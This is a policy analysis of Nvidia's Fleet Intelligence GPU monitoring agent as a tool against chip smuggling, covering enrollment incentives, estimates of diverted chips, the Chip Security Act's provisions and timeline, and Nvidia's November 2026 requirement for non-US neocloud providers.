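Large cloud companies have the engineers to monitor their own machines, and Converge Digest reports that cloud operators are among those building competing tools. These companies may also prefer not to show Nvidia how busy their chips are, since that could help it judge how badly they need the next shipment. Nvidia also runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud.

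An ordinary company that owns a few hundred GPUs is less likely to have such tools. It could use DCGM, Nvidia's existing monitoring program, but Tom's Hardware points out that DCGM users have to build their own dashboards and systems for combining the data. Fleet Intelligence would save it that work, though the location record would be almost useless to a company whose GPUs are all in one building.

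Customers can also get some of the benefits without enrolling. The agent can run health checks on a server and pass the results to Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, without sending anything to Nvidia. A customer who does this keeps its operating data private but loses Nvidia's hosted dashboard and analysis. Nvidia gets no evidence of where the GPUs are, even though the customer has installed its agent.

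Nvidia also offers the service to tenants, and an independent view of a rented machine's health could help them in a dispute with the owner. But installing the agent requires administrator rights, which tenants often lack if they rent only part of a machine. Bare-metal tenants usually have those rights. Lambda, for example, advertises that its bare-metal customers get full control of the hardware stack. A tenant who controls the operating system can probably remove the agent, so a neocloud that wants to keep its whole fleet enrolled may need to forbid removal in the rental contract.

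Governments that run isolated systems can use the agent's offline mode, but the hosted service requires connecting the machines to Nvidia, which would end their isolation. A defense ministry may have good reasons to keep its GPUs' location secret, so its absence from the service would not be evidence of smuggling.

### Data, security and mistaken suspicion

Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that location verification had raised privacy and security questions, especially for operations that cross borders. Some countries restrict what data can leave their territory, and public institutions may have stricter rules. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that if Washington made location verification a condition of a license exception, the requirement could extend even to research institutions in Europe and Asia.

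Nvidia replies, as it did in its dispute with Beijing, that customers can inspect the agent's code, that the agent is read-only, and that customers manage their own data. Customers have more control over their data than that last reply might suggest, because they can switch off any of the agent's 23 monitoring components and leave performance measurements out of what they send, according to Nvidia's configuration guide.

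With these settings, an operator could send the serial numbers and attestation results that export officials want but withhold power use and utilization, which a customer would most like to keep from its supplier. The operator would lose much of the operational benefit, so this option makes most sense for a large cloud company that already has its own monitoring.

The security objection is also partly justified. Any program that an administrator installs on every server gives attackers one more thing to exploit. NVIDIA's release notes for version 1.3.0 of the agent list a fix to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input. There is no sign that anyone exploited the flaw, and in current versions only an administrator on the server can reach the agent's interface by default. Publishing the code makes such flaws easier to find for both defenders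 and attackers. The agent is meant to be read-only, but its code could still contain bugs.

An honest company may worry most that the software will report the wrong location. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS guidance that requires exporters to ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and bars them from deliberately avoiding inconvenient facts. If a customer's servers appeared to be in China, Nvidia might have to investigate before selling that customer more chips. Even if the cause was a badly configured proxy, the customer's next delivery could be delayed by weeks.

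While enrollment is voluntary and few customers enroll, a company can avoid this risk by not enrolling. If not enrolling came to look suspicious, companies would have more reason to enroll.

### The diverters

A company that plans to send GPUs to a forbidden destination has the strongest reason not to install the agent. TechSpot objected that the software covers customers who are willing to be checked and misses the chips that matter most.

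Burga answers a version of this objection. A smuggler can easily take a chip offline to keep it from reporting that it is in China. But the chip will also stop confirming that it is somewhere else, so BIS will know which chips to investigate. As honest owners enroll more of their chips, the unenrolled chips become a smaller and more suspicious group.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia has sold 1,000,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 2% of them, and none of the diverted chips are enrolled.

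| Honest chips enrolled | Honest chips not enrolled | Diverted chips | Diverted share of all unenrolled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 980,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| 60% | 392,000 | 20,000 | 4.9% |
| 80% | 196,000 | 20,000 | 9.3% |
| 95% | 49,000 | 20,000 | 29% |
| 99% | 9,800 | 20,000 | 67% |

If *d* is the share of all chips that smugglers have diverted and *e* is the share of honest chips that are enrolled, the last column is

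*d* ÷ [*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*)]

Enrollment does little to help identify diverted chips until nearly all legitimate chips are enrolled. Enrolling the first 60% of legitimate chips raises the diverted share of unenrolled chips from 2% to only 4.9%, and that share does not reach half until about 98% of legitimate chips are enrolled. If the 100,000 GPUs Nvidia currently has enrolled were part of this million, the share would be 2.2%, barely above the 2% expected without the software.

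Investigators do not need to be nearly certain that an unenrolled buyer is diverting chips. They would investigate buyers rather than individual chips. Suppose there are 2,000 buyers, 40 of them diverters, and each has 500 chips that it handles the same way. If no one enrolls, investigators have all 2,000 buyers to look into. If 95% of the honest buyers enroll and none of the diverters do, 138 buyers remain, including the 40 diverters. A small agency could plausibly investigate 138 companies.

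The result also depends on how common diversion is. If smugglers had diverted 0.2% of all chips and owners enrolled 95% of the honest ones, diverted chips would make up less than 4% of unenrolled chips. If smugglers had diverted 10%, the figure would be 69%. This suggests concentrating on the customers who pose the highest risk. In a group of 50,000 chips where smugglers have diverted 20% and owners enroll 60% of the honest ones, diverted chips make up 38% of unenrolled chips, compared with 4.9% in the whole population. Enrolling every American university would help enforcement much less than enrolling most neoclouds in a few countries.

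The weakest part of the example is the assumption that no diverted chip is enrolled. A smuggler could enroll a server in Shenzhen through a proxy in Kuala Lumpur. If smugglers did this for half of the diverted chips, and 95% of legitimate chips were enrolled, only 17% of the unenrolled chips would be diverted. The other 10,000 diverted chips would have records that made them look legitimate. The argument from missing reports therefore works only if false enrollment is difficult, and it is unclear how difficult Fleet Intelligence makes it.

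### A list of chips and someone to follow up

Burga was writing about chips that all have a location feature and are expected to use it. When the agent is optional, most unenrolled chips have never reported. Without a list of the chips Nvidia has sold and who has them now, nobody can tell that a chip is missing from the service.

Nvidia presumably knows the serial numbers of the chips it ships but often doesn't know who owns them after a resale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could set up a central registry of chip ownership. The registry would need cooperation from resellers and foreign governments to cover resales abroad, and some may refuse.

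The list would also have to account for chips that break. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 4,500 of 1,000,000 chips would fail annually. Over four years, about 18,000 would fail, almost as many as the 20,000 diverted chips in the example. An owner could claim that a smuggled chip had burned out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips declared broken or obsolete go through verified decommissioning, much like the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials.

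Someone also has to follow up, and Avellar and Grunewald do not expect the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 to close the agency's resource gap. They suggest using private auditors accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation system exists yet. They also propose random return requests, in which BIS names a chip by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline is intended to prevent the owner from first bringing the chip back from another country. BIS could send these requests to owners of unenrolled chips, which would be cheaper than visiting them all.

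*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that verification cannot physically stop anyone from breaking the rules and that compliance depends on threats such as blocking further sales. This threat matters a lot to a neocloud that wants Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, but the people most likely to misuse chips are also the least likely to respond to it. They may, for example, buy through a shell company that is set up for a single purchase and can then disappear.

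### Getting more customers to enroll

The US government could encourage enrollment without a new law by making chips easier to get for customers who enroll. A license exception used to let companies in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year. Burga proposed cutting that limit to 200 in places with a high risk of diversion, unless the chips had certified security features such as location verification. BIS has since rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the exception, but it could attach similar terms to the licenses it now requires for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries.

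Burga cites as precedent a 2016 exemption for sensitive data that companies protect with strong encryption. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the exemption's standard. However, Fleet Intelligence might not qualify under Burga's plan, because an administrator can remove Nvidia's agent with a few commands. The plan requires features that are hard to circumvent and that either resist tampering or reveal it.

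*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests exempting companies with a strong compliance record from licensing if they notify the authorities whenever they resell or move a chip. Enrolled companies could document such a record more easily. The exemption would mainly reward established operators, which are probably the least likely to smuggle, but their enrollment would still be useful because the argument from missing reports depends on honest companies enrolling.

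Nvidia can also use its contracts to require monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Contract terms take effect faster than a new export rule and can target particular customers. But they reach only companies that deal with Nvidia, and a buyer who gets servers from a small reseller may not.

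Nobody seems to have publicly advocated using warranty or insurance terms to encourage enrollment, though both could work. Nvidia could offer a longer warranty on enrolled GPUs, and insurers could charge less to cover them against theft. Smugglers would probably ignore both offers, since returning a diverted chip for repair could expose them, but honest owners who had not bothered to enroll would have a reason to do so.

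Faster licensing would also appeal to diverters. A diverter could promise to enroll, receive 500 GPUs and withdraw them from the service a month later. But Nvidia would then have the account name, the serial numbers and the time of each server's last report, which is a much better lead than it would have if the chips had never been enrolled.

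## How lawmakers and analysts judged the software

Members of Congress proposed mandatory location verification almost seven months before Nvidia announced its optional software. Much of the later argument about the software was therefore over whether Nvidia had shown that this requirement was practical or had made it unnecessary.

### What Washington wanted by December 2025

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, planned to have regulators write rules for tracking chips, to make sure they were where their export licenses allowed, and for stopping improperly licensed chips from starting up. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. The independent technical experts Reuters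 interviewed agreed.

The Chip Security Act would have made only the tracking compulsory. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, was the lead sponsor, and Foster was a cosponsor. The original text, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with export licenses would also have had to promptly report credible information about diversion.

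The bill called only for an assessment of more intrusive controls. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Commerce Department would have considered whether chips also needed mechanisms that check their workload, reduce their performance or shut them down.

The White House asked for less in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that the government explore location verification for advanced chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that this work was under way. The recommendation set no deadline and required nothing of chipmakers.

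### How the bill changed

The bill became more flexible as it advanced. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 15, 2025) added audits and certifications as alternatives to electronic checks and extended a deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

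The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost the government, expected this one to create enough extra work at BIS for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031 (CBO 2026). That would pay for people to write rules and process applications, but not for many site visits.

Huizenga then offered an updated text as an amendment to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026, dated June 28). In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate was also set to include the Chip Security Act in its version, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

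Attaching a bill to the NDAA greatly improves its chances of passing, since Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. It also makes the bill hard for a president to reject without vetoing the whole NDAA. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that President Trump might have to bargain.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, opposed including the chip bills in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), he argued on November 17 for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

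Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, seems to have been the last obstacle in the negotiations. He signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the final lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that the text could come out within days. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was close to passing, but negotiators could still change it.

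### The software and the bill compared

This comparison uses the text of June 28, 2026, and the final defense bill may differ. The comparison describes Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia released it in May, before the company required certain foreign cloud companies to use it.

| Question | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to use it? | Nobody. Owners and tenants can choose to enroll | Companies that export, re-export or transfer covered chips abroad. The Commerce Department would define the categories, and could set different rules for different regions and companies |
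| Which chips? | Nvidia data-center GPUs from Ampere onward. Attestation needs Blackwell or newer | Export-controlled AI chips for data centers, and computers that contain them, from any maker. Chips in the United States are exempt |
| What counts as verification? | A signed identity check, plus a location whose source Nvidia does not document | On-site audits, certification by a trusted company, timed checks from a trusted landmark server, or another method that the Commerce Department accepts |
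| Who learns of a discrepancy? | The customer can see the record, and Nvidia holds the data. Nvidia documents no automatic report to BIS | BIS, if the Commerce Department includes a reporting duty in its final rule |
| What follows? | Nothing automatic. Nvidia says it cannot disable the chip | The Commerce Department could check who owns the chip and where it is. Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control law |

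The bill is stricter than the software in some ways and looser in others. For example, an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could comply without Fleet Intelligence or any other tracking software. It would have to certify regularly that all its chips are accounted for, and the Commerce Department would have to agree that the company kept continuous and secure control of them. The bill calls this certification an attestation, meaning a statement by the company rather than a signature from a chip.

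A Malaysian neocloud that had enrolled every GPU in Fleet Intelligence might still not meet the bill's requirements. The bill's electronic option is a timed check from a landmark server, and Nvidia's public documents do not show that the software makes one. The Commerce Department might accept the software under the last option, which covers any mechanism that can "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted a chip, but an IP address and a label the customer typed in would be weak evidence of that.

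The bill's list of options makes it weaker than supporters sometimes suggest. After the committee vote, the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* described a bill that would require location verification and make chipmakers report possible diversion. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could choose audits instead of electronic checks, and the final rule "may include" the reporting duty. The department could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

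A less prominent provision would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Investigators now lack such a list of chips and owners, so this provision may matter as much as the choice of mechanism.

The bill would also cover some older chips that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest. It applies to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as first exports, so a company in Malaysia that resold a used H200 would need an acceptable mechanism for the chip. The software can currently provide only the chip's serial number and the server's recorded location.

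### When the rules would take effect

The June text spreads the work over several years. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, the main deadlines would be roughly these:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department recommends mechanisms to Congress | Late July 2027 |
| The department proposes regulations | Late September 2027 |
| A final rule requires a mechanism for covered chips | End of December 2027 |
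| The department assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed | End of December 2028 |
| The department may require stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after that assessment |

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that this timeline is far too slow. The complaint is reasonable given how fast AI and its chips are changing. But the dates are upper limits, and Rehman urges people to press the department to act sooner.

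Rehman also objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. If a company knows that inspectors come every January, it can borrow or move chips in time for the visit. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at random or at very short notice. The June text allows the Commerce Department to do the same but doesn't require it.

### Whether a requirement is feasible

On March 3, 2026, three weeks before the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, came out against the bill. In a statement (SIA, 2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that complex, costly and unproven security features could undermine trust in American chips.

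The method is hardly new, given its long history on the internet. Grunewald told Transformer that it already has commercial uses, besides the demonstration on Nvidia's H100.

"Untested" is a fairer description. A demonstration on a few chips does not show how often the test would wrongly fail honest owners across hundreds of data centers, and nobody has published that figure. The 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence show that Nvidia can run a monitoring agent on a large scale, but they do not show that error rate or whether Nvidia can reliably locate chips whose owners want to hide them.

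In a joint letter, the CCIA and other trade associations urged lawmakers to have industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, evaluate the technology before writing any requirement into law. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the associations also said that someone must validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the act could take effect. The Fund calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can validate the technology at that scale until it has been deployed.

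Many of the GPUs in Fleet Intelligence are presumably in buildings whose addresses nobody disputes. Nvidia and NIST could time replies from a sample of them, compare the results with the true locations, and then ask testers to fake a few locations. A sample of 200 data centers would be much more informative than 10,000 servers in one place. This would produce the missing error rates, though it would not validate the software globally. The bill gives the Commerce Department about seven months to assess mechanisms before it recommends any.

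Neuffer's objection rests mainly on the word "infeasible," and the June text of the bill largely addresses that concern. It would require the Commerce Department to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and to use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. The bill does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips. If timed checks did not work, the department could use audits instead. The industry's complaint about an "on-chip" mandate applies much more to the first version of the bill than to this one.

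This flexibility also creates a risk for supporters. If the Commerce Department disliked electronic checks, it could conclude that only audits were feasible, and the act would then do little more than add to the site visits Nvidia already makes.

### What Foster says Nvidia told him

Foster undercut the industry's position in an MIT Technology Review interview published on November 12, 2026. He said Nvidia representatives had privately acknowledged that the company could meet the bill's technical requirements. When technical safeguards came up, he said, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview.

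Foster added that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm his account. The only evidence for the story is therefore Foster's memory of private conversations, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia was not adopting such measures voluntarily.

Even so, the account is plausible. Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters eleven months earlier that its software could indicate which country a chip was in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Foster's version goes further because it concerns compliance with the bill. A company could build software that roughly estimates which country a chip is in and still doubt that the estimate would satisfy a regulator.

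Foster's account also does not necessarily contradict the Semiconductor Industry Association. The association represents many companies, and some of them may not have Nvidia's attestation system or its engineers. A requirement that Nvidia could meet easily might be difficult for a smaller chip designer. But if Foster is right, the association's doubts have little bearing on Nvidia, whose chips have been at the center of the smuggling cases.

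MIT Technology Review had also asked Nvidia in October whether customers or officials could use Fleet Intelligence to prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, it said that "Governments and media have found insignificant diversion of controlled US products" and called the diversion a drop in the bucket compared with the computing power China already has at home.

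That reply is about the size of the problem, and would be a reason to skip verification even if it worked perfectly. It is also hard to reconcile with the trade data on Malaysia and with Grunewald's estimate of how much China relies on smuggled and remotely accessed chips. Martin reported that Nvidia answered more directly on November 30, when it said it would require foreign neoclouds to use the tool to help combat possible smuggling and diversion.

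Summaries of the interview are slightly misleading about the bill's electronic option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) refers to a GPU that signals its location when it comes online. The June text instead calls for a check through a trusted landmark server, which does not depend on the chip to report its own location. Bot Mutiny adds that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged ping-based checks the most cost-effective of the bill's options.

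### What supporters made of the software

Supporters of a mandate found useful evidence in the monitoring that Nvidia already offered. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chips already transmit plenty of telemetry about temperature and power use, so adding a location check to the same stream would require minimal technical change.

The argument is sound for collecting data, because Fleet Intelligence already has a location field that Nvidia can fill in with very little effort. Designing a location check that works against a smuggler takes more work than adding a field. Temperature readings are useful because the operator wants them to be right, whereas a smuggler wants the reported location to be wrong.

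The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. In the meantime, it considers ping-based checks a powerful and cheap deterrent, especially for large data centers, whose operators would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

Having more chips helps with only some kinds of check. A proxy that fools an IP lookup could relay the reports of 10,000 GPUs almost as easily as those of ten, since health data uses little bandwidth. The foundation's confidence in timed checks is therefore little reason to trust the location Fleet Intelligence currently displays.

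The foundation also recommends the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward whistleblowers who report export violations. These rewards could complement location checks well, because an employee who sets up a false proxy knows about a deception that can't be detected from reply times.

Conservative groups that favor tighter controls on China backed the bill too. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to support it the day before the committee vote. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation in May, Dorsey (2026) said of the chips behind frontier AI models that "we have no idea where they go". That is too strong, because Nvidia had at least some evidence about enrolled GPUs by then, but it fairly describes the chips that matter most to BIS, those whose owners haven't told anyone where they are.

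### Whether a voluntary tool is enough

TechSpot objected in December 2025 that smugglers could decline to install the software. Opponents of a mandate need to explain why this does not matter, but few have tried. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* comes close to doing so. It accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology.

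That is an argument against compulsion, but it does not solve the enforcement problem. A shell company that will close after one shipment has no commercial reason to enroll. Missing reports would be informative only if nearly all honest owners enrolled, and a free dashboard is unlikely to persuade that many.

Nvidia's November decision to require enrollment from foreign neoclouds weakens the argument further, because the company would have had no reason to do so if it thought voluntary enrollment was enough. Nvidia could still argue that a supplier's contract is better than a law, because the supplier can change the terms quickly and apply them only where the risk is high. But the June text gives the Commerce Department some of the same freedom by letting it vary the mechanism by region and company.

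### Trust, sales and security

Opponents' more serious worry is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents a moderate version of this concern. It credits the draft legislation it examined with excluding consumer hardware and not requiring kill switches, but warns that a badly calibrated law could erode the trust that American dominance in chips depends on.

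Chow reported that when the bill headed for the Senate's defense package in July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. In March, Martindale pointed out in *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* how wary China had been when it merely suspected that Nvidia's GPUs contained trackers. Actual trackers could be a much greater obstacle to sales.

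By December, Nvidia had fewer sales in China to lose, because it had stopped counting on licensed sales there. The June text also does not direct anyone to add tracking hardware. The argument about lost sales is stronger for buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe, who have not banned anything but may not like an American agency keeping a record of their machines. No one has published evidence of how many of them would buy elsewhere, or where they could get comparable chips.

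Some companies, by contrast, expect verification to help sales. On June 18, 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better verification would reassure buyers and sellers and lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". Burga made a similar case for the technology in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, saying "you can have your cake and eat it too".

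For this to happen, the government has to offer something in return. If a verified chip faced the same licensing delays as an unverified one, its maker would pay for verification and gain little. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would recommend ways of relaxing export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but would not have to relax any. So the six companies may be right about the sales, but the bill alone would not produce them.

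The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that an adversary who learned to exploit the security mechanism might find out where governments and armed forces keep their chips, since the same chips are sold in the United States and allied countries. The June text exempts chips in the United States, but the exemption may not help if chipmakers put the mechanism into firmware that they ship worldwide.

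The harm from an attack would depend on what the mechanism can reveal. An attacker who read a country estimate from an ordinary cloud server would learn little beyond what the server's IP address already reveals. The most sensitive military machines should be on isolated networks, where they would not respond to a landmark. The bill would also authorize a central record of every exported chip and its user, which is a more attractive target. The bill's supporters have a better answer on kill switches, because the June text explicitly does not direct the Commerce Department to require them or anything else that would hinder a chip's functions.

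Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he will introduce a bill to require licenses for operating advanced GPUs, with a check that the license is valid before a chip can connect. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Nvidia would have a much stronger case against licensing than it has against location checks, because a chip that needs permission to work is close to what Reber meant by a kill switch.

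## The 2026 requirement for cloud companies outside the United States

On November 30, 2026, before Congress had finished work on the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced in a press release that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for "non-US Neocloud providers", to help combat possible smuggling and diversion. A year earlier, it had described the software as opt-in.

### What Nvidia specified

The announcement devotes one short passage to Fleet Intelligence, which leaves out most of what a customer would need to know:

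| Question | Nvidia's answer in that passage |
|---|---|
| Who has to use it? | "Non-US Neocloud providers", with no definition |
| On which chips? | None given |
| From when? | None given |
| Under what contract or supply terms? | None given |
| What happens to a company that refuses? | None given |
| What happens if a chip appears to be in the wrong place? | None given |
| Who uses the records? | Customers, who can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits |

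The technology commentator Nick Patience wrote that Nvidia "now requires" the software, but Nvidia wrote only that it will require it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that the records are used in BIS audits. But under Nvidia's wording, the customer does the verifying, and Nvidia does not commit to sending BIS anything.

The term "non-US" could refer to the company or to the data center. Nvidia most likely means the company's nationality, since the term describes providers. In that case the requirement covers a Singaporean neocloud's GPUs in Texas but not an American neocloud's GPUs in Malaysia. BIS also considers a buyer's nationality in its licensing rules for the five higher-risk countries.

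Nvidia also did not set a minimum configuration. Customers can currently turn off attestation and inventory updates in the agent's settings, so a company could install the software and send little data useful to an auditor. Attestation would not be available at all on Hopper and older chips. To help enforce export controls, the requirement would have to specify which data customers must send and how often.

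### Who can still decline

On the natural reading, the software remains optional for American companies, including neoclouds such as Lambda and the largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also do much besides renting out GPUs. The requirement also would not cover universities, hospitals, governments and ordinary companies that buy GPUs for their own use, wherever they are, because they are not neoclouds.

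Some foreign companies are harder to classify. For example, Nvidia has not explained whether a telephone company in Jakarta that rents out a few thousand GPUs as a sideline would count as a neocloud.

Nvidia did not distinguish between new purchases and chips it has already sold, so it may expect a foreign neocloud that bought GPUs in 2024 to enroll them. A foreign manufacturer that bought the same GPUs that year would not have to enroll them, and neither would someone who bought them second-hand for private use.

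### The weeks before the announcement

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive around November 12, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Jensen Huang says he did not believe. The board reportedly forced him out, according to Martin.

Senior Democrats on two congressional committees responded on November 12 by opening an investigation into the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026), published the same day, describes wider demands in Congress, including for oversight of the Commerce Department's handling of export policy.

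The board reinstated Huang on November 23. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he later told senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Nvidia announced the software requirement a week after he came back. The next day, House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

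The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted something to show Congress, though the company has not explained why it stopped relying on customers' consent. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg considers the compliance overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The shift is clearest on remote computing, where Nvidia now supports legislation to give the Commerce Department's new rules a firmer legal basis. On smuggling, it promised to work with Congress and the administration but did not endorse the Chip Security Act.

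### The officers and the board committee

Nvidia had begun to change its oversight before Huang returned. On November 17, while Colette Kress was interim chief executive, the company announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. The committee was to meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams were to report directly to both the committee and Kress.

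That second reporting line could matter a good deal because an employee who finds that an important customer's GPUs have disappeared can tell directors without going through the chief executive. Huang told senators that his business team had managed the relationship with Megaspeed throughout, but a company should not have to rely on that kind of assurance.

Nvidia announced on November 30 that it was adding a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. The post was vacant when the company announced the requirement because it was still considering outside candidates. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, as will a new vice president for global intelligence. The vice president's team includes people who have worked in government, and Martin reports that it will assess the national security risk of products, services and customers.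 It is unclear which of these people would investigate a suspicious Fleet Intelligence record, or who could stop a shipment because of one.

### What Huang told the Senate

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), calls Fleet Intelligence a technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". In December 2025, an Nvidia official had described it to Reuters as a tool for tracking performance. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together. The statement does not describe how the software determines a location or cite any case in which it caught a smuggler.

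Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked Huang whether chips were being smuggled. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang replied. He also pointed to "sources of leakages" along the supply chain between Nvidia and the data centers (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Huang whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had transferred chips to China. Huang answered that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the inventory in the data centers with what it had shipped, and found no evidence to support the claims. But when Van Hollen asked about the affiliates, Huang said Nvidia was learning about them through media reports and did not yet know them all, according to the transcript by Decoding Fox News.

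Nvidia can send inspectors only to companies it knows about, and it cannot tell an affiliate to enroll in Fleet Intelligence if it does not know the affiliate exists. Megaspeed ended up on Nvidia's internal no-sell list. According to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the third hour of the hearing, Huang said that ownership was not the reason, but he did not recall Megaspeed being anything other than a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. A company on that list has little to lose by leaving Fleet Intelligence, because Nvidia has already stopped selling to it.

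Nvidia is continuing its post-shipment visits, which would work better combined with the software. An inspector could record which serial numbers were in a building and which internet address the servers used. If some of those servers later stopped reporting or appeared at a new address, Nvidia would know which building to visit again. Nvidia has not said it plans to do this.

### What changes for a company that buys from Nvidia

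A foreign neocloud that leaves the software off may now find it harder to get more chips. How much harder depends on whether Nvidia would really withhold them.

Nvidia already seems willing to withhold GPUs to get information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must disclose their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before Nvidia allocates any GPUs. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if their intended data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published these terms. If the report is right, Nvidia could enforce the use of Fleet Intelligence through the same allocation process, though it has not said that it will.

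The customer lists could also help detect remote rental, which location data cannot do. A list might reveal a Chinese customer if the neocloud is truthful and the tenant is not using a front company. But delayed data centers have nothing to do with export controls, so Nvidia probably wants some of this information to decide who gets scarce chips.

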